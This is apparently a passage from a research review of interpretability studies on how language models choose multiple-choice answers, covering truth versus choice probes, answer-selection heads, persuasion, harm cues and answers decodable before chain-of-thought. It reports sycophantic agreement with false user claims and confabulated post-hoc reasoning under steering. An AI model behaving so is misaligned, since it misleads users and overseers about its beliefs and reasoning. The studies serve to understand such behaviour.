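Mueller, Geiger and colleagues found independent support for this order in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. They tried to transfer either the answer's position or its letter from one prompt to another. If the first prompt has its answer in fourth place and uses the letters W to Z, while the second uses A to D, transferring the position should make the model answer D, and transferring the letter should make it answer Z. They separated the two in many layers, but they don't explain how the model computes the position.

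Wong and colleagues did not retrain their probe on the shuffled prompts, though, so its failure at the line break shows only that it relied on position. The letter may still be in the activations there, and their patching results suggest that each option's letter is present quite early.

### Moving the score from one option to another

For these experiments, Wong and colleagues made a changed copy of each prompt by swapping either two letters or two texts, so that the correct letter was different. They then copied activations from the original run into the changed run and measured how far the original letter recovered:

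faithfulness = (patched − changed) / (original − changed),

where each term is the model's raw score for the original letter in that run. If the score is 10 in the original run, 2 in the changed run and 8 after patching, faithfulness is 0.75.

At each option's line break, the researchers copied either the whole activation vector or only its component along the probe's direction. They also had to choose whether to match options between the two prompts by text or by letter. For example, "white" might be option A and "grey" option B in the original prompt, with the order reversed in the changed one. Matching by text then copies the activation from "white" to "white", while matching by letter copies it from A to A, which means from "white" to "grey".

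| Swapped in the prompt | Options matched by | Llama, probe direction | Llama, whole vector | Qwen, probe direction | Qwen, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Letters | Text | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Texts | Letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Texts | Text | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

Patching along the probe's direction works only when the options match by letter. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the feature is tied to the letter, but a plain score for each option would produce nearly the same pattern. White is correct in both prompts, so its score is high in both, and copying it from white to white changes almost nothing. Copying it from white to grey gives the wrong option a high score and shifts the model's answer towards grey. On this reading, the experiment shows that the score influences the answer, strongly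 in Llama and more weakly in Qwen, but doesn't show that the score is tied to letters.

The whole vector seems to carry the letter. Copying it from white to white after a swap of letters fully restored Llama's original answer (1.02), presumably because the vector included "A".

Patching the second probe's four-way signal, by contrast, had almost no effect at the line break after the last option or at "Answer", but a large effect at the opening bracket, where faithfulness exceeded 1. The winner is therefore readable at the end of the options before that signal has much effect on the output. One explanation that fits both experiments is that heads near the output read the scores at the individual options directly, without using the summary at the end of the list.

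### Correct or chosen?

It is unclear whether the score at the line break represents truth or choice, partly because the paper describes its labels in two ways. The formal definition uses the correct option as the label. But the description of the experiment gives the target as the option "the model will select as correct", and counts a success when the probe recovers "the true correct option (the language model's output)". The second probe has the same problem. The introduction says it predicts the letter the model outputs, but the methods use the correct option as the label.

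On ARC-Easy, the two descriptions usually apply to the same option. If a model is 90% accurate on the roughly 236 test questions, the correct and chosen options differ on only about 24.

The paper's other tests don't show whether the direction represents truth or the model's preference for an option. On the colour questions, the option named in the text is also the correct one and almost always the one the model chooses. Shuffling the letters separates an option's letter from its position, but the correct answer and the model's answer still move together. Patching shows that the direction affects the output, which would happen if it represented truth and the model used truth to choose, or if it represented a preference for that option on any grounds. Scoring the same probe on the model's errors against both the answer key and the model's output would give some indication of which it represents.

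Earlier studies used data that hide the difference between the chosen letter and the correct one even more thoroughly. Lieberum and colleagues used six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well, and Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only between prompts that the model answered correctly. This makes sense for tracing how a model succeeds, but on such data the name "chosen letter heads" would fit as well as "correct letter heads".

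### Correct-answer features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) have proposed a more specific mechanism for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They break the model's activations into features, which are directions that each respond to a recognisable kind of content. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so they can write it as a sum over pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side, and see which pairs make a head attend where it does.

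Kamath and colleagues asked a model in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. They found a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of 1945. This feature matches one at the last token that represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Because of the match, certain attention heads, which Goel and colleagues call answer selection heads, attend to 1945 and copy the letter information stored there to the last token. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the correct-answer feature on option B in the input to these heads and strengthened it on A or C, the model's answer changed.

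This fits the other findings. Wong and colleagues found a score in the same place, and their whole-vector results suggest the letter is there too. In *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024), Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues had already described "select-and-copy" heads, which choose an option by its meaning and copy its label.

### The argument from rock-paper-scissors

The LessWrong post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* gives two arguments that this can't be the main mechanism. The theoretical one uses a question about which of two hands wins in rock-paper-scissors. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, but if rock is the first option, the model's activations at rock are the same whichever hand comes second, so no feature there can mark rock as correct in one case and incorrect in the other.

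That rules out the strict version, in which every option carries its own verdict, but not a looser one. The model could give rock a neutral score of 0, then give the second option +1 if it is paper and −1 if it is scissors. Picking the highest score would give the right answer every time. Later tokens can also record information about earlier options. In the colour task, Wong and colleagues found that the activations at each letter differ according to whether the option before it was correct.

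The second argument is experimental and starts with prompts that put the question after the options. The model can't mark an option as correct before it has seen the question, so in general the option's tokens can't carry a correct-answer feature. The post's author looked for pairs of a Llama 3 model and a question set with at least 90% accuracy in both formats, and studied three. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct answered science questions, Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct matched words to definitions, and the base version of Llama 3.2-3B identified which option repeated a given word.

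For each pair, the author ranked the attention heads by their direct effect on the correct letter and kept those that together supplied 80% of the total. The two formats gave nearly identical lists, with the same top heads in the same order. Since the heads can't be using correct-answer features when the question comes last, the author infers that the models mainly use some other mechanism in both formats.

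The author acknowledges that the experiment covers only Llama 3 models and that a list of heads gives an incomplete picture of a mechanism. A correct-answer feature might act indirectly, or through the same heads that handle the other format, and then this analysis couldn't detect it. Models could also sometimes use such a feature to aid another mechanism.

The 90% threshold for selecting cases is a further weakness. If a model depends on marking options as it reads, its accuracy should drop when the question comes last, and the threshold excludes those cases. The paper describes the differences in accuracy as fairly small, but Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 55.2% on one question set.

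### The same heads, reading different things

A head's place on a list doesn't show what its queries and keys contain. The same head could search for the option marked as a match in one format and for a fruit in the other. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities in Llama-3.3-70B, with tasks such as finding the fruit in a list of objects.

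When the question came after the list, the model relied on attention heads that the researchers call filter heads. In these heads, the query at the last token represents the condition, such as "is a fruit", and the keys represent what each item is. When the researchers copied the queries from a prompt asking for a fruit into a prompt with a different list and a different request, the model picked the fruit from the new list in 86% of cases. In a version with lettered options, disabling 45 filter heads cut accuracy to 0.4%, while disabling 45 random heads left it at 100%.

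When the question came first, transferring the queries had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was checking each item as it read and storing the result as a flag on that item. To remove any flag, they replaced each item's activations with ones from a neutral text containing the same word. After this, accuracy was 46.1% with the question first and 96.1% with the question last, and the second figure shows that the replacement itself does little harm. They also planted the flag on an item that matched neither question, by copying activations from a prompt in which that item was the right answer. With the question first, the model then picked that item.

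These results weaken the inference in the LessWrong post. Llama appears to use different methods depending on whether the question comes first or last, though the two methods can share heads. Queries from a question-first prompt still worked in 40% of cases when moved to a question-last prompt. But the post's main conclusion holds, because a model that loses its stored flags and still gets 46% right must be using something else. Guessing from five options would give 20%. Most quizzes put the question first, so stored flags probably matter more on them than the post suggests.

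### Does the selector need a truth score?

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads that most influence the answer to four-option questions in four families of open models. In Llama 3, the strongest is a single head in layer 17. They passed the average activations of each option's tokens through the head's copying weights, and the result matched the head's actual output for that option with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The head therefore copies whichever option it attends to. Its attention depends mainly on one feature of the option's tokens, and changing that feature changes the answer. Persuasive text can also shift the feature towards a wrong option, so the feature doesn't simply record which option is correct.

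Answer selection heads don't seem to be specific to multiple-choice questions either. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied one such head in Claude 3.5 Haiku across ordinary text, and none of the passages that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, the head still copied from the token it attended to, but it attended to that token because a feature marked some other content as relevant. "Correct answer" seems to be one of many such marks. The researchers checked only a handful of examples and are not sure that the head has a single function.

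The flags that Sen Sharma and colleagues found also mark whether an option matches the request rather than whether it is true. A peach, for example, matches a request for a fruit but is neither true nor false. On a quiz that asks which of four statements is false, such a flag should mark the false statement, which a truth probe would score lowest.

The best evidence that truth matters comes from one step earlier, when the model marks an option. On a factual question, Kamath and colleagues trace the mark on 1945 partly to a feature for 1945 as the end of World War II. The model's knowledge therefore contributes to the mark. We would expect this if the model had a general selector that takes truth as one input, but also if it read out truth directly. The two explanations would differ on a choice between Emma and Ruth, where a general selector could use a mark that has nothing to do with facts.

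Testing this with probes is complicated. Luger and colleagues found that the features marking relevant content in different settings are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream but close together once the head converts them into keys. A probe trained on the option tokens of a quiz could therefore fail completely on names even if the same head makes both choices. A probe that reads the head's keys would have a better chance of finding what the two choices have in common.

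## When harm cues or persuasion change the answer

A factual question can also separate choice from truth if something in the prompt leads the model to answer wrongly. Suppose a model answers "Mercury" to the planet question, but "Venus" when the researcher adds a sentence before it. An internal signal that tracks the model's final choice should switch to Venus, while one that tracks the correct answer should stay on Mercury. But the added sentence may also have changed what the model believes, in which case a signal that tracks belief would switch to Venus too.

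Harm cues should separate what a model believes from what it chooses to say more clearly than persuasion does. If a user asking about planets announces a harmful purpose, the model has a reason to withhold the answer but no new information about planets. If the user instead argues that the answer is Venus, that argument is apparent evidence, and a model that responds to evidence may revise what it represents as true.

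### A harmful purpose

In the harm-cue test by Goel and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on 129 two-option questions fell from 100% to 48.1%. A model that always withheld the right answer would score 0%, so the result looks less like consistent withholding than like a failure to find the right option.

They considered three explanations. The model might represent the wrong option as correct, it might select the right option and later reverse the decision, or it might never select the right option. To test the first, they added up the activation of the correct-answer feature, their stand-in for belief, over each option's tokens. The harm cue weakened the feature, but it was still stronger on the correct option in 93% of cases. If that figure covers all 129 questions, there are about nine exceptions, so the feature was stronger on the correct option for at least 58 of the 67 questions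 the model got wrong.

The answer selection heads often attended to the wrong option. A late reversal would have left them attending to the correct one, which leaves the third explanation. The usual match between the correct-answer feature and the last token still raises a head's attention score for an option, but a harm-detection feature, paired with a refusal feature at the last token, lowers it.

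Suppose the usual match adds 4 to the correct option's attention score and 1 to the wrong option's, so the correct option gets 95% of the attention split between them. If the harm and refusal features subtract 4 from the correct option's score and 0.5 from the wrong one's, the scores become 0 and 0.5, and the correct option's share drops to 38%. The correct-answer feature is as strong as before, but the head now copies mostly from the wrong option.

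Goel and colleagues checked this account by weakening the refusal signal inside the model. Accuracy rose to 93%, and the heads' attention moved back towards the correct option. Interventions on harm detection worked less consistently, and the researchers don't yet know why. The base model, which has not had the further training that turns it into an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the harm cue. Goel and colleagues call the work preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

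The study's evidence about belief depends on what the correct-answer feature represents. The feature can't simply represent the final choice, because it mostly stayed on the correct option when the choice moved. But it could represent either the option the model takes to be true or the option it would pick by default, on whatever grounds, before refusal interferes. On a factual quiz these are the same option, so the 93% fits both readings. Asking the model to choose between the names Emma and Ruth would distinguish them, because neither name is a correct answer and only a feature for the default pick should be stronger on the name the model prefers.

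The exceptions are also hard to interpret, because the harm cue may have changed the model's belief on those questions, or the feature may be a poor measure of that belief. Goel and colleagues leave the exceptions to future work and don't say whether they are the same questions as the 7% that stayed wrong after the intervention.

### An argument for the wrong option

Sun and colleagues asked four open models 489 four-option factual questions. Each question came with nine short appeals for the same wrong option, three based on logic, three on credibility and three on emotion. For example, one appeal praised Christopher Columbus as a skilled navigator when the right answer was Ferdinand Magellan. The user presented each appeal as a personal view, while the system's instructions told the model to put accuracy before agreement.

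The researchers then looked for attention heads that carry the effect. In prompts on which an appeal had clearly worked, they replaced one head's output, or only its attention weights, with the values from a run without the appeal. The last two columns give the resulting rise in the correct option's probability, in percentage points, for the head with the largest effect in each model.

| Model | Accuracy without an appeal | Correct answers that switched to the promoted option | Rise after restoring the head's output | Rise after restoring only its attention |
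|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.8% | 42.5% | 47.3 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.5% | 30.2% | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48.1% | 54.6% | 36.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.1% | 53.0% | 36.1 | 28.2 |

A single attention head, which Sun and colleagues call a decision head, accounts for much of the switch in answers, mainly through where it attends. In Llama, the head's outputs form four clusters, one for each option, arranged like the corners of a triangular pyramid. The output jumps from the correct option's corner to the promoted option's corner when persuasion works, and otherwise stays where it was.

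Sun and colleagues approximated the head's attention score for option j, which depends mainly on a single feature of the option's tokens, as

scoreⱼ ≈ c · (v · r) · (u · rⱼ),

where r is the residual-stream vector at the last token, rⱼ is the vector at the end of option j, u and v are fixed directions, and c is a positive constant. Only u · rⱼ differs between the options, so the option with the highest value gets the most attention.

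They fitted u to the head's own attention scores, not to labels for the correct or chosen option. To check that u matters, they removed this signal from the head's keys and added it back at a single option, with eight times its usual standard deviation. On the factual questions, the models then picked that option 56% to 90% of the time. Random directions gave 25%, the rate expected if the change had no effect.

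Persuasive text shifts this number through earlier heads, which read keywords in the appeal and write to the options' tokens. When the researchers replaced the promoted answer's name with a description, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, switches to that answer fell from 42.5% to 30.7% in Llama and from 53.0% to 21.0% in Qwen. Part of the effect may therefore come from repeating the name, which would be hard to call a change of belief, but the description may also have weakened the argument. The same decision heads still had the largest effects without the names.

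### Did the belief move as well?

Sun and colleagues trained probes to tell the correct option's tokens from the promoted option's after persuasion had succeeded. The probes were 81% to 90% accurate on new questions, but this doesn't establish that the models still represented the truth. The model had chosen the promoted option in all of these prompts, so a probe could score well by reading the choice and reversing it, or by recognising which option the appeal favours. Using prompts where the correct and chosen options always differ, instead of prompts where they always match, doesn't separate correctness from choice, because a linear probe can give the choice signal a negative weight.

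The researchers got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they trained a small correction to the decision heads' keys, limited to two directions per head. On new questions with an appeal, it raised accuracy from 53.7% to 75.1% in Llama and from 48.8% to 90.1% in OLMo. The correction could have learned to avoid the promoted option, but the model would still have had to find the correct one among the other three. Two directions also can't store the answers to questions outside the training data. So some information about the correct option, or at least the model's original preference for it, must survive the appeal.

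The redirected attention alone doesn't show whether belief has changed, because the same heads also help with justified changes of answer. Sun and colleagues tested this on BBQ with pairs of prompts, one with too little information to settle a question and the other with the missing evidence added. Copying the Llama decision head's output from the second prompt into the first changed the answer from "cannot be determined" to the supported option in 44.6% of pairs. In Qwen, copying the best head's output did so in only 6.0%.

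Behavioural evidence also suggests that models treat a user's claim as information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier models questions they could answer, along with claims supporting wrong answers. The models followed claims from sources described as reliable more often than claims from the user. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see their answers barely changed how often they followed the user. If they were only trying to please the user, they should have done so less often in that case. But a model could also have learned to repeat users' claims regardless of who sees the answer, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly establish what a model thinks beyond its answers.

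In open models, disabling a small set of weights that supports deference to users also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. This agrees with the BBQ result, and it means that the same mechanism may be involved whether a model is being misled or informed.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) repeats the original question without the persuasive context and counts a changed answer as a genuine change of belief. But a language model keeps no memory between separate prompts, so if the new prompt contains nothing from the conversation, a different answer can come only from chance in the sampling. If the new prompt contains part of the conversation, the earlier argument may still be affecting the answer.

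### Two accounts of giving in

Studies of internal activations disagree about what happens when a model adopts a user's mistake. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that the model registers the error and goes along with it. Across twelve open models, the attention heads that respond most strongly to a user's false belief had a median overlap of 67% with those that respond most strongly to an isolated false statement. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised how often it agreed with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

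The shared heads evidently help the model avoid agreeing with a user's false belief, but it is less clear that they signal an error when the model does agree. The comparison averages over prompts in which the user is wrong, and Gemma agreed with the user in only 28% of them, so the signal could come mostly from the cases where it did not agree. The unchanged accuracy also suggests that the model has another way to judge isolated facts. These heads may therefore carry something narrower than the model's belief.

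Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked only at questions on which the model gave in to the user. They compared two prompt changes that lead Llama-3.1-8B to print a different letter. In one, the user states a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". In the other, the researchers swap two option letters, so the model prints a new letter for the same correct answer. They then copied the last token's vector from the original run into each changed run, layer by layer. Copying began to restore the original letter around layer 12 after a user's opinion, but only at layer 17 after a letter swap.

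The opinion therefore reaches the last token before the model retrieves an answer. The later heads that retrieve the answer carry the correct one when the user gives no opinion, and the user's wrong one when the user gives an opinion. These probes identify one of four letters, so they can't succeed by reversing a signal, and the heads thus appear to carry the choice rather than the truth. Chen and colleagues conclude that the opinion biases the selection itself. Goel and colleagues' harm cues also affected the selection rather than a later step.

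This is consistent with the model also registering the error elsewhere, such as at the options' own tokens. Different kinds of pressure may also work differently. Chen and colleagues found that another set of heads suppressed the original answer when the user only asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer.

### When the stand-in for belief moves

A change in a truth probe's scores under pressure doesn't prove that the model's beliefs changed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers. The probe's scores also reversed, so false answers scored as factual. The probe had apparently learned to detect the appropriate answer, which is usually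 the true one.

Training a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts removed the overlap between true and expected answers that had misled the first probe. The new probe had to find a signal that tracks the truth even when the expected answer reverses. But it still reversed on some questions during longer conversations. After a dialogue in which the model claimed to be conscious, the probe scored false answers about the model's consciousness as more factual than true ones, while its scores for unrelated facts stayed fairly stable.

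In another dialogue, two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, and the probe's scores switched back and forth with the role. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits role-play better than a lasting change in what the model believes. If persuasion causes a similar shift, the model could have accepted the argument or could only be playing someone who has.

### What a question without a right answer would add

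Harm cues or persuasion can almost completely remove the overlap between what a model takes to be true and what it chooses. With Goel and colleagues' harm cue, even a perfect truth signal would predict the model's choice only about half the time. But the choice then overlaps with the pressure, so a probe meant to detect choice might instead detect harm, or which option an appeal promotes. Questions without a right answer don't need such a cue to separate choice from truth.

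Sun and colleagues' second task comes close to a question without a right answer. The model picks the best of four web pages for a search query, with no answer key. The researchers use the model's original choice as the reference, then add an instruction to one page telling the model to favour it. In Llama and OLMo, the decision head from the factual questions again had the largest effect on the choice, and in Gemma it had the second largest.

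This is some evidence for a shared selector, but some pages are more relevant than others, so the task still has something like better and worse answers. Sun and colleagues also fitted the direction u separately for each task, so the same head could be using one signal to rank facts and another to rank pages.

Pandey's results on opinions give that possibility some empirical support. For contested claims with no factual answer, many of the same heads were again among the most active in five models, but the direction they wrote to was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness (absolute cosine similarity below 0.14). Baez and colleagues had found similar directions for facts and opinions in Gemma-3-12B. The two results don't directly conflict, because Baez and colleagues compared giving in with holding firm, while Pandey compared agreement with disagreement.

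A more direct test would be to fit u on factual questions and apply it unchanged to pairs such as Emma and Ruth. The decision head copies the option it attends to, so raising the signal at Ruth would probably make the model choose Ruth whatever the signal normally represents. Measuring whether the signal is already higher at the name the model prefers would be more informative.

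## Answers readable before the reasoning is written

In most of the experiments so far, the model had to answer immediately. Many models instead write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. If a probe can predict the answer before the model writes any reasoning, the written steps may have little to do with how the model chose it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for reasoning "generated after the conclusion has already been established". The researchers tested for it by cutting the reasoning off midway and checking whether the answer changed, whereas a probe looks for the early conclusion inside the model.

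### Predicting the answer from a colon

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, asked five models four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion about the order of three objects follows from the premises, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether an action is socially acceptable. The work grew out of a LessWrong post that covered only Gemma 2 9B and, in place of the anachronism questions, asked whether two questions were similar.

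Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues recorded the residual-stream vector at that last colon and then let the model write its reasoning and answer. They sorted 500 training questions by the model's final answer, averaged the vectors in each group, and used the difference as the probe:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

A new question's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and w. Because the labels are the model's own answers, this is a choice probe. The researchers randomised whether "yes" was option A or B, so w can't simply represent a letter.

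The table gives the probe's AUC on new questions at its best layer, with the model's accuracy after reasoning in brackets.

| Model | Anachronisms | Logical deduction | Social acceptability | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (77.2%) | 0.688 (62.2%) | 0.996 (81.2%) | 0.924 (76.4%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (87.8%) | 0.878 (89.6%) | 0.996 (88.6%) | 0.956 (89.0%) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (67.2%) | 0.707 (67.6%) | 0.993 (85.4%) | 0.808 (74.2%) |
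| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (78.8%) | 0.690 (83.2%) | 0.998 (86.6%) | 0.903 (81.0%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (87.0%) | 0.778 (88.6%) | 0.998 (86.4%) | 0.961 (87.0%) |

In the forum post, the AUC for question similarity also passed 0.9 at some layer.

These probes probably track more than the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got 32.8% of the anachronism questions wrong. If its errors were spread equally over its yes and no answers, a randomly chosen "yes" and a randomly chosen "no" would both be wrong about 11% of the time, and a perfect truth signal would rank those pairs backwards. Its AUC for the model's answers could therefore be at most about 0.89, but the probe reached 0.988. The argument is weaker if nearly all the wrong answers were "yes" or nearly all were "no". It also doesn't rule out that the model believed its wrong answers.

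The probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B scored 65.4% on those questions without reasoning and 89.6% with it, so it presumably works out many of the answers as it writes. But models that gained more from reasoning didn't always have worse probe results. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, yet its probe had the highest AUC on this task, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and its probe had the lowest. The smaller model may have had no stable answer for the probe to read.

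### How firmly the model holds its early answer

A probe can predict an answer that the model is not committed to. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each combination of model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the model changed at most 20% of its answers. The two exceptions were on the sports task, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32%.

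The researchers then replaced the reasoning with an edited version that contained a mistake and implied the opposite answer. This changed between 52% and 78% of the answers on anachronisms, 16% and 54% on sports, 18% and 40% on logical deduction, and 10% and 38% on social acceptability. The answers on anachronisms were the easiest to overturn, even though they were among the most predictable. The paper's usual term, "pre-committed answer", seems too strong for these cases. The probe detects a strong leaning, but the model often changes its answer when the reasoning in its context supports the opposite one.

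### Steering towards the wrong answer

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the answer by adding αw to the activations at one layer, for every token the model generated, with α between −20 and 20. When they steered the model towards the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly, it gave the wrong answer in over half of the cases.

That figure means little by itself, because a model too disrupted to reason would also change half of its answers by guessing between the two options. The researchers therefore steered along random directions of the same length, at right angles to w. These changed some answers, and the rate generally levelled off near 50%. Steering along w was more effective for every model and task. The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random directions had less effect on them.

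When steering worked, the written reasoning often went wrong in one of two ways, which the forum post illustrates with Gemma 2 9B. In one example, the question was whether it is plausible that Wayne Rooney threw a touchdown in the Super Bowl. The steered model correctly wrote that Rooney plays soccer and that touchdowns belong to American football, but then concluded that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this non-entailment, because the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. In another, the model correctly described De'Aaron Fox as a basketball player but added the false claim that bicycle kicks are common in basketball. The researchers call this confabulation, because the false premise supports the answer the model was steered towards.

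In the forum post, GPT-4 classified 34 of 69 steered sports answers (49%) as non-entailment and 31 (about 45%) as confabulation. The later results for all tasks and models are less clear-cut. Cox and colleagues checked their new judge, GPT-5-mini, on a random sample of 200 steered answers. It had labelled 40 as non-entailment, 47 as confabulation and 108 as "hallucination", where a premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow either. It called the other five sound, which must be a mistake because every answer in the sample was wrong. On a second run, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Hallucination became more common as steering grew stronger, so in many of these cases the intervention may simply have damaged the model's reasoning.

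Non-entailment is evidence that steering can change the answer without going through the written reasoning. If steering worked only by altering the reasoning, the new reasoning should support the new answer. But the researchers kept steering while the model wrote the answer, so they may just have made the word "plausible" more likely at the end. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping steering before the final sentence. Confabulation is harder to explain this way, since the model invents the false premise before it reaches the answer.

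### A belief in the answer or a decision to give it

The forum post describes the probe's direction as representing belief in an answer, but also uses it as evidence that the model decides in advance and then justifies its decision. These are different claims. If steering changed only the decision, the model would still represent bicycle kicks as part of soccer, and its text about De'Aaron Fox would misreport what it represents. If steering changed the belief, the model's reasoning would be mistaken but faithful to what it now represents as true.

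The post calls the second possibility "corrupted beliefs". Steering probably alters many features at once, so a push towards "plausible" might lead the model to represent Lionel Messi as a basketball player. A push towards "implausible" could work more simply, by making the model deny whatever it would normally recall.

The post replies that this can't easily explain steering in the other direction. To make "LeBron James took a penalty kick" plausible, the model has to place James in soccer, place penalty kicks in basketball, or assign both to a third sport. Random errors would rarely put both in the same sport. They would if steering made the model associate everything with one sport, such as tennis, but the invented premises involved many different sports. The post concludes that the model more likely plans its reasoning around an answer it already has.

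This reply is a convincing argument against random damage, but it doesn't rule out a change in the model's belief about the conclusion. Someone told by a reliable source that the sentence about Fox is plausible might infer that basketball has something called a bicycle kick. A model that represents the sentence as plausible before recalling the facts could fill in a matching premise in the same way. The false premises would then fit the answer because the model derived them from a false belief, without separately deciding to defend the answer.

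The tokens each direction favours also suggest that it reflects a judgement about the sentence. Cox and colleagues found these tokens by multiplying each w by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. Many of the results were gibberish, but Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave a fairly clear pattern. The "yes" end of the direction favoured "impossible" on anachronisms, while the "no" end favoured "Impossible" and "incompatible" on sports. The answer is yes for an anachronistic sentence and no for an implausible sports sentence, so the direction seems to follow what the answer means more than the word "yes" itself.

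Cox and colleagues therefore think the probes find general concepts, such as plausibility, whose activation determines the answer. If so, the direction represents something closer to what the model takes to be true than to a separate choice. The experiments can't show whether this is right, because a model that represents a sentence as implausible will normally also choose "implausible".

A decision to act might be easier to separate from a belief. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model calls an external tool, such as a function that changes the volume. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Before either model had written any reasoning, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. This prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning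 more than 80% of the time, so the decision may sometimes have changed during the reasoning.

Steering at the highest strength changed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song when the only available tool controlled the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it wrote that the user must want the volume function, then set the volume to 100.

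As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models with a true-or-false direction taken from a logic dataset. This changed none of the decisions, which suggests that the tool-calling direction isn't just a general truth direction. But a direction that had no effect on anything would give the same result, so the control would be stronger if the researchers had shown that the true-or-false direction changes what the models judge to be true. A single direction can also carry information about both choice and truth, like the preference direction that separates true statements from false ones.

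Cox and colleagues had less success with the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. Their probe's AUC passed 0.9 only on anachronisms, and on every task, steering worked hardly better than steering in a random direction. They suggest that such models settle more of their answers while reasoning. The architecture could also explain the weaker results, since GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its components. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique.

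A similar signal may exist for each option of a multiple-choice question. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports a "correctness direction" in three model families. It appears on the last few tokens of each option and on the delimiter after it, close to where Wong, Nouwen and Gatt found their score for each option in plain quizzes. Steering the models along this direction led them to invent reasoning for the option the steering favoured. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, much as the probes of Cox and colleagues did worst on logical deduction.

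The paper interprets the direction as the model's belief that an option is correct. If so, the invented reasoning is again what we would expect from a model given a false belief.

### Do social questions have a right answer?

The social questions might avoid the ambiguity, because no fact makes an action acceptable. The probes predicted the models' leanings about as well on them as on anachronisms, with AUCs of 0.993 to 0.998, and better than on sports. Written reasoning made little difference to accuracy. In four of the five models, misleading reasoning changed fewer answers on the social questions than on any other task. But Cox and colleagues trained a separate probe for each task, so the scores don't show whether the same direction is involved across tasks.

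In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the social direction favours words such as "flourishing" at one end and "unacceptable" and "prohibited" at the other, so it appears to represent approval rather than historical possibility. Approval could still be a belief, because "most people consider this acceptable" is a claim that can be true or false. The model's answer may reflect only what it represents as the usual opinion. There is much less of a usual opinion on whether to choose the name Emma or Ruth.

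The social questions also have "correct" answers, because Cox and colleagues took them from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday actions and rules of conduct that paid annotators had judged, and treated its labels as correct. The models agreed with those labels 81% to 89% of the time. For four of the five models, this agreement is higher than their accuracy on anachronisms, so the social questions are even worse than those factual questions at separating the answer a model chooses from the "correct" one.

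Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) note in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* that most of the dataset's 292,000 rules had only one annotator. Most of these labels are therefore one person's judgment, not a majority opinion. For 400 rules, 50 people each estimated how many others would agree with the rule. Their estimates matched each other no better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.032, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This makes the labels a poor guide to what "most people" think, but it doesn't show that they are arbitrary, because people can agree with a rule while disagreeing about how popular it is.

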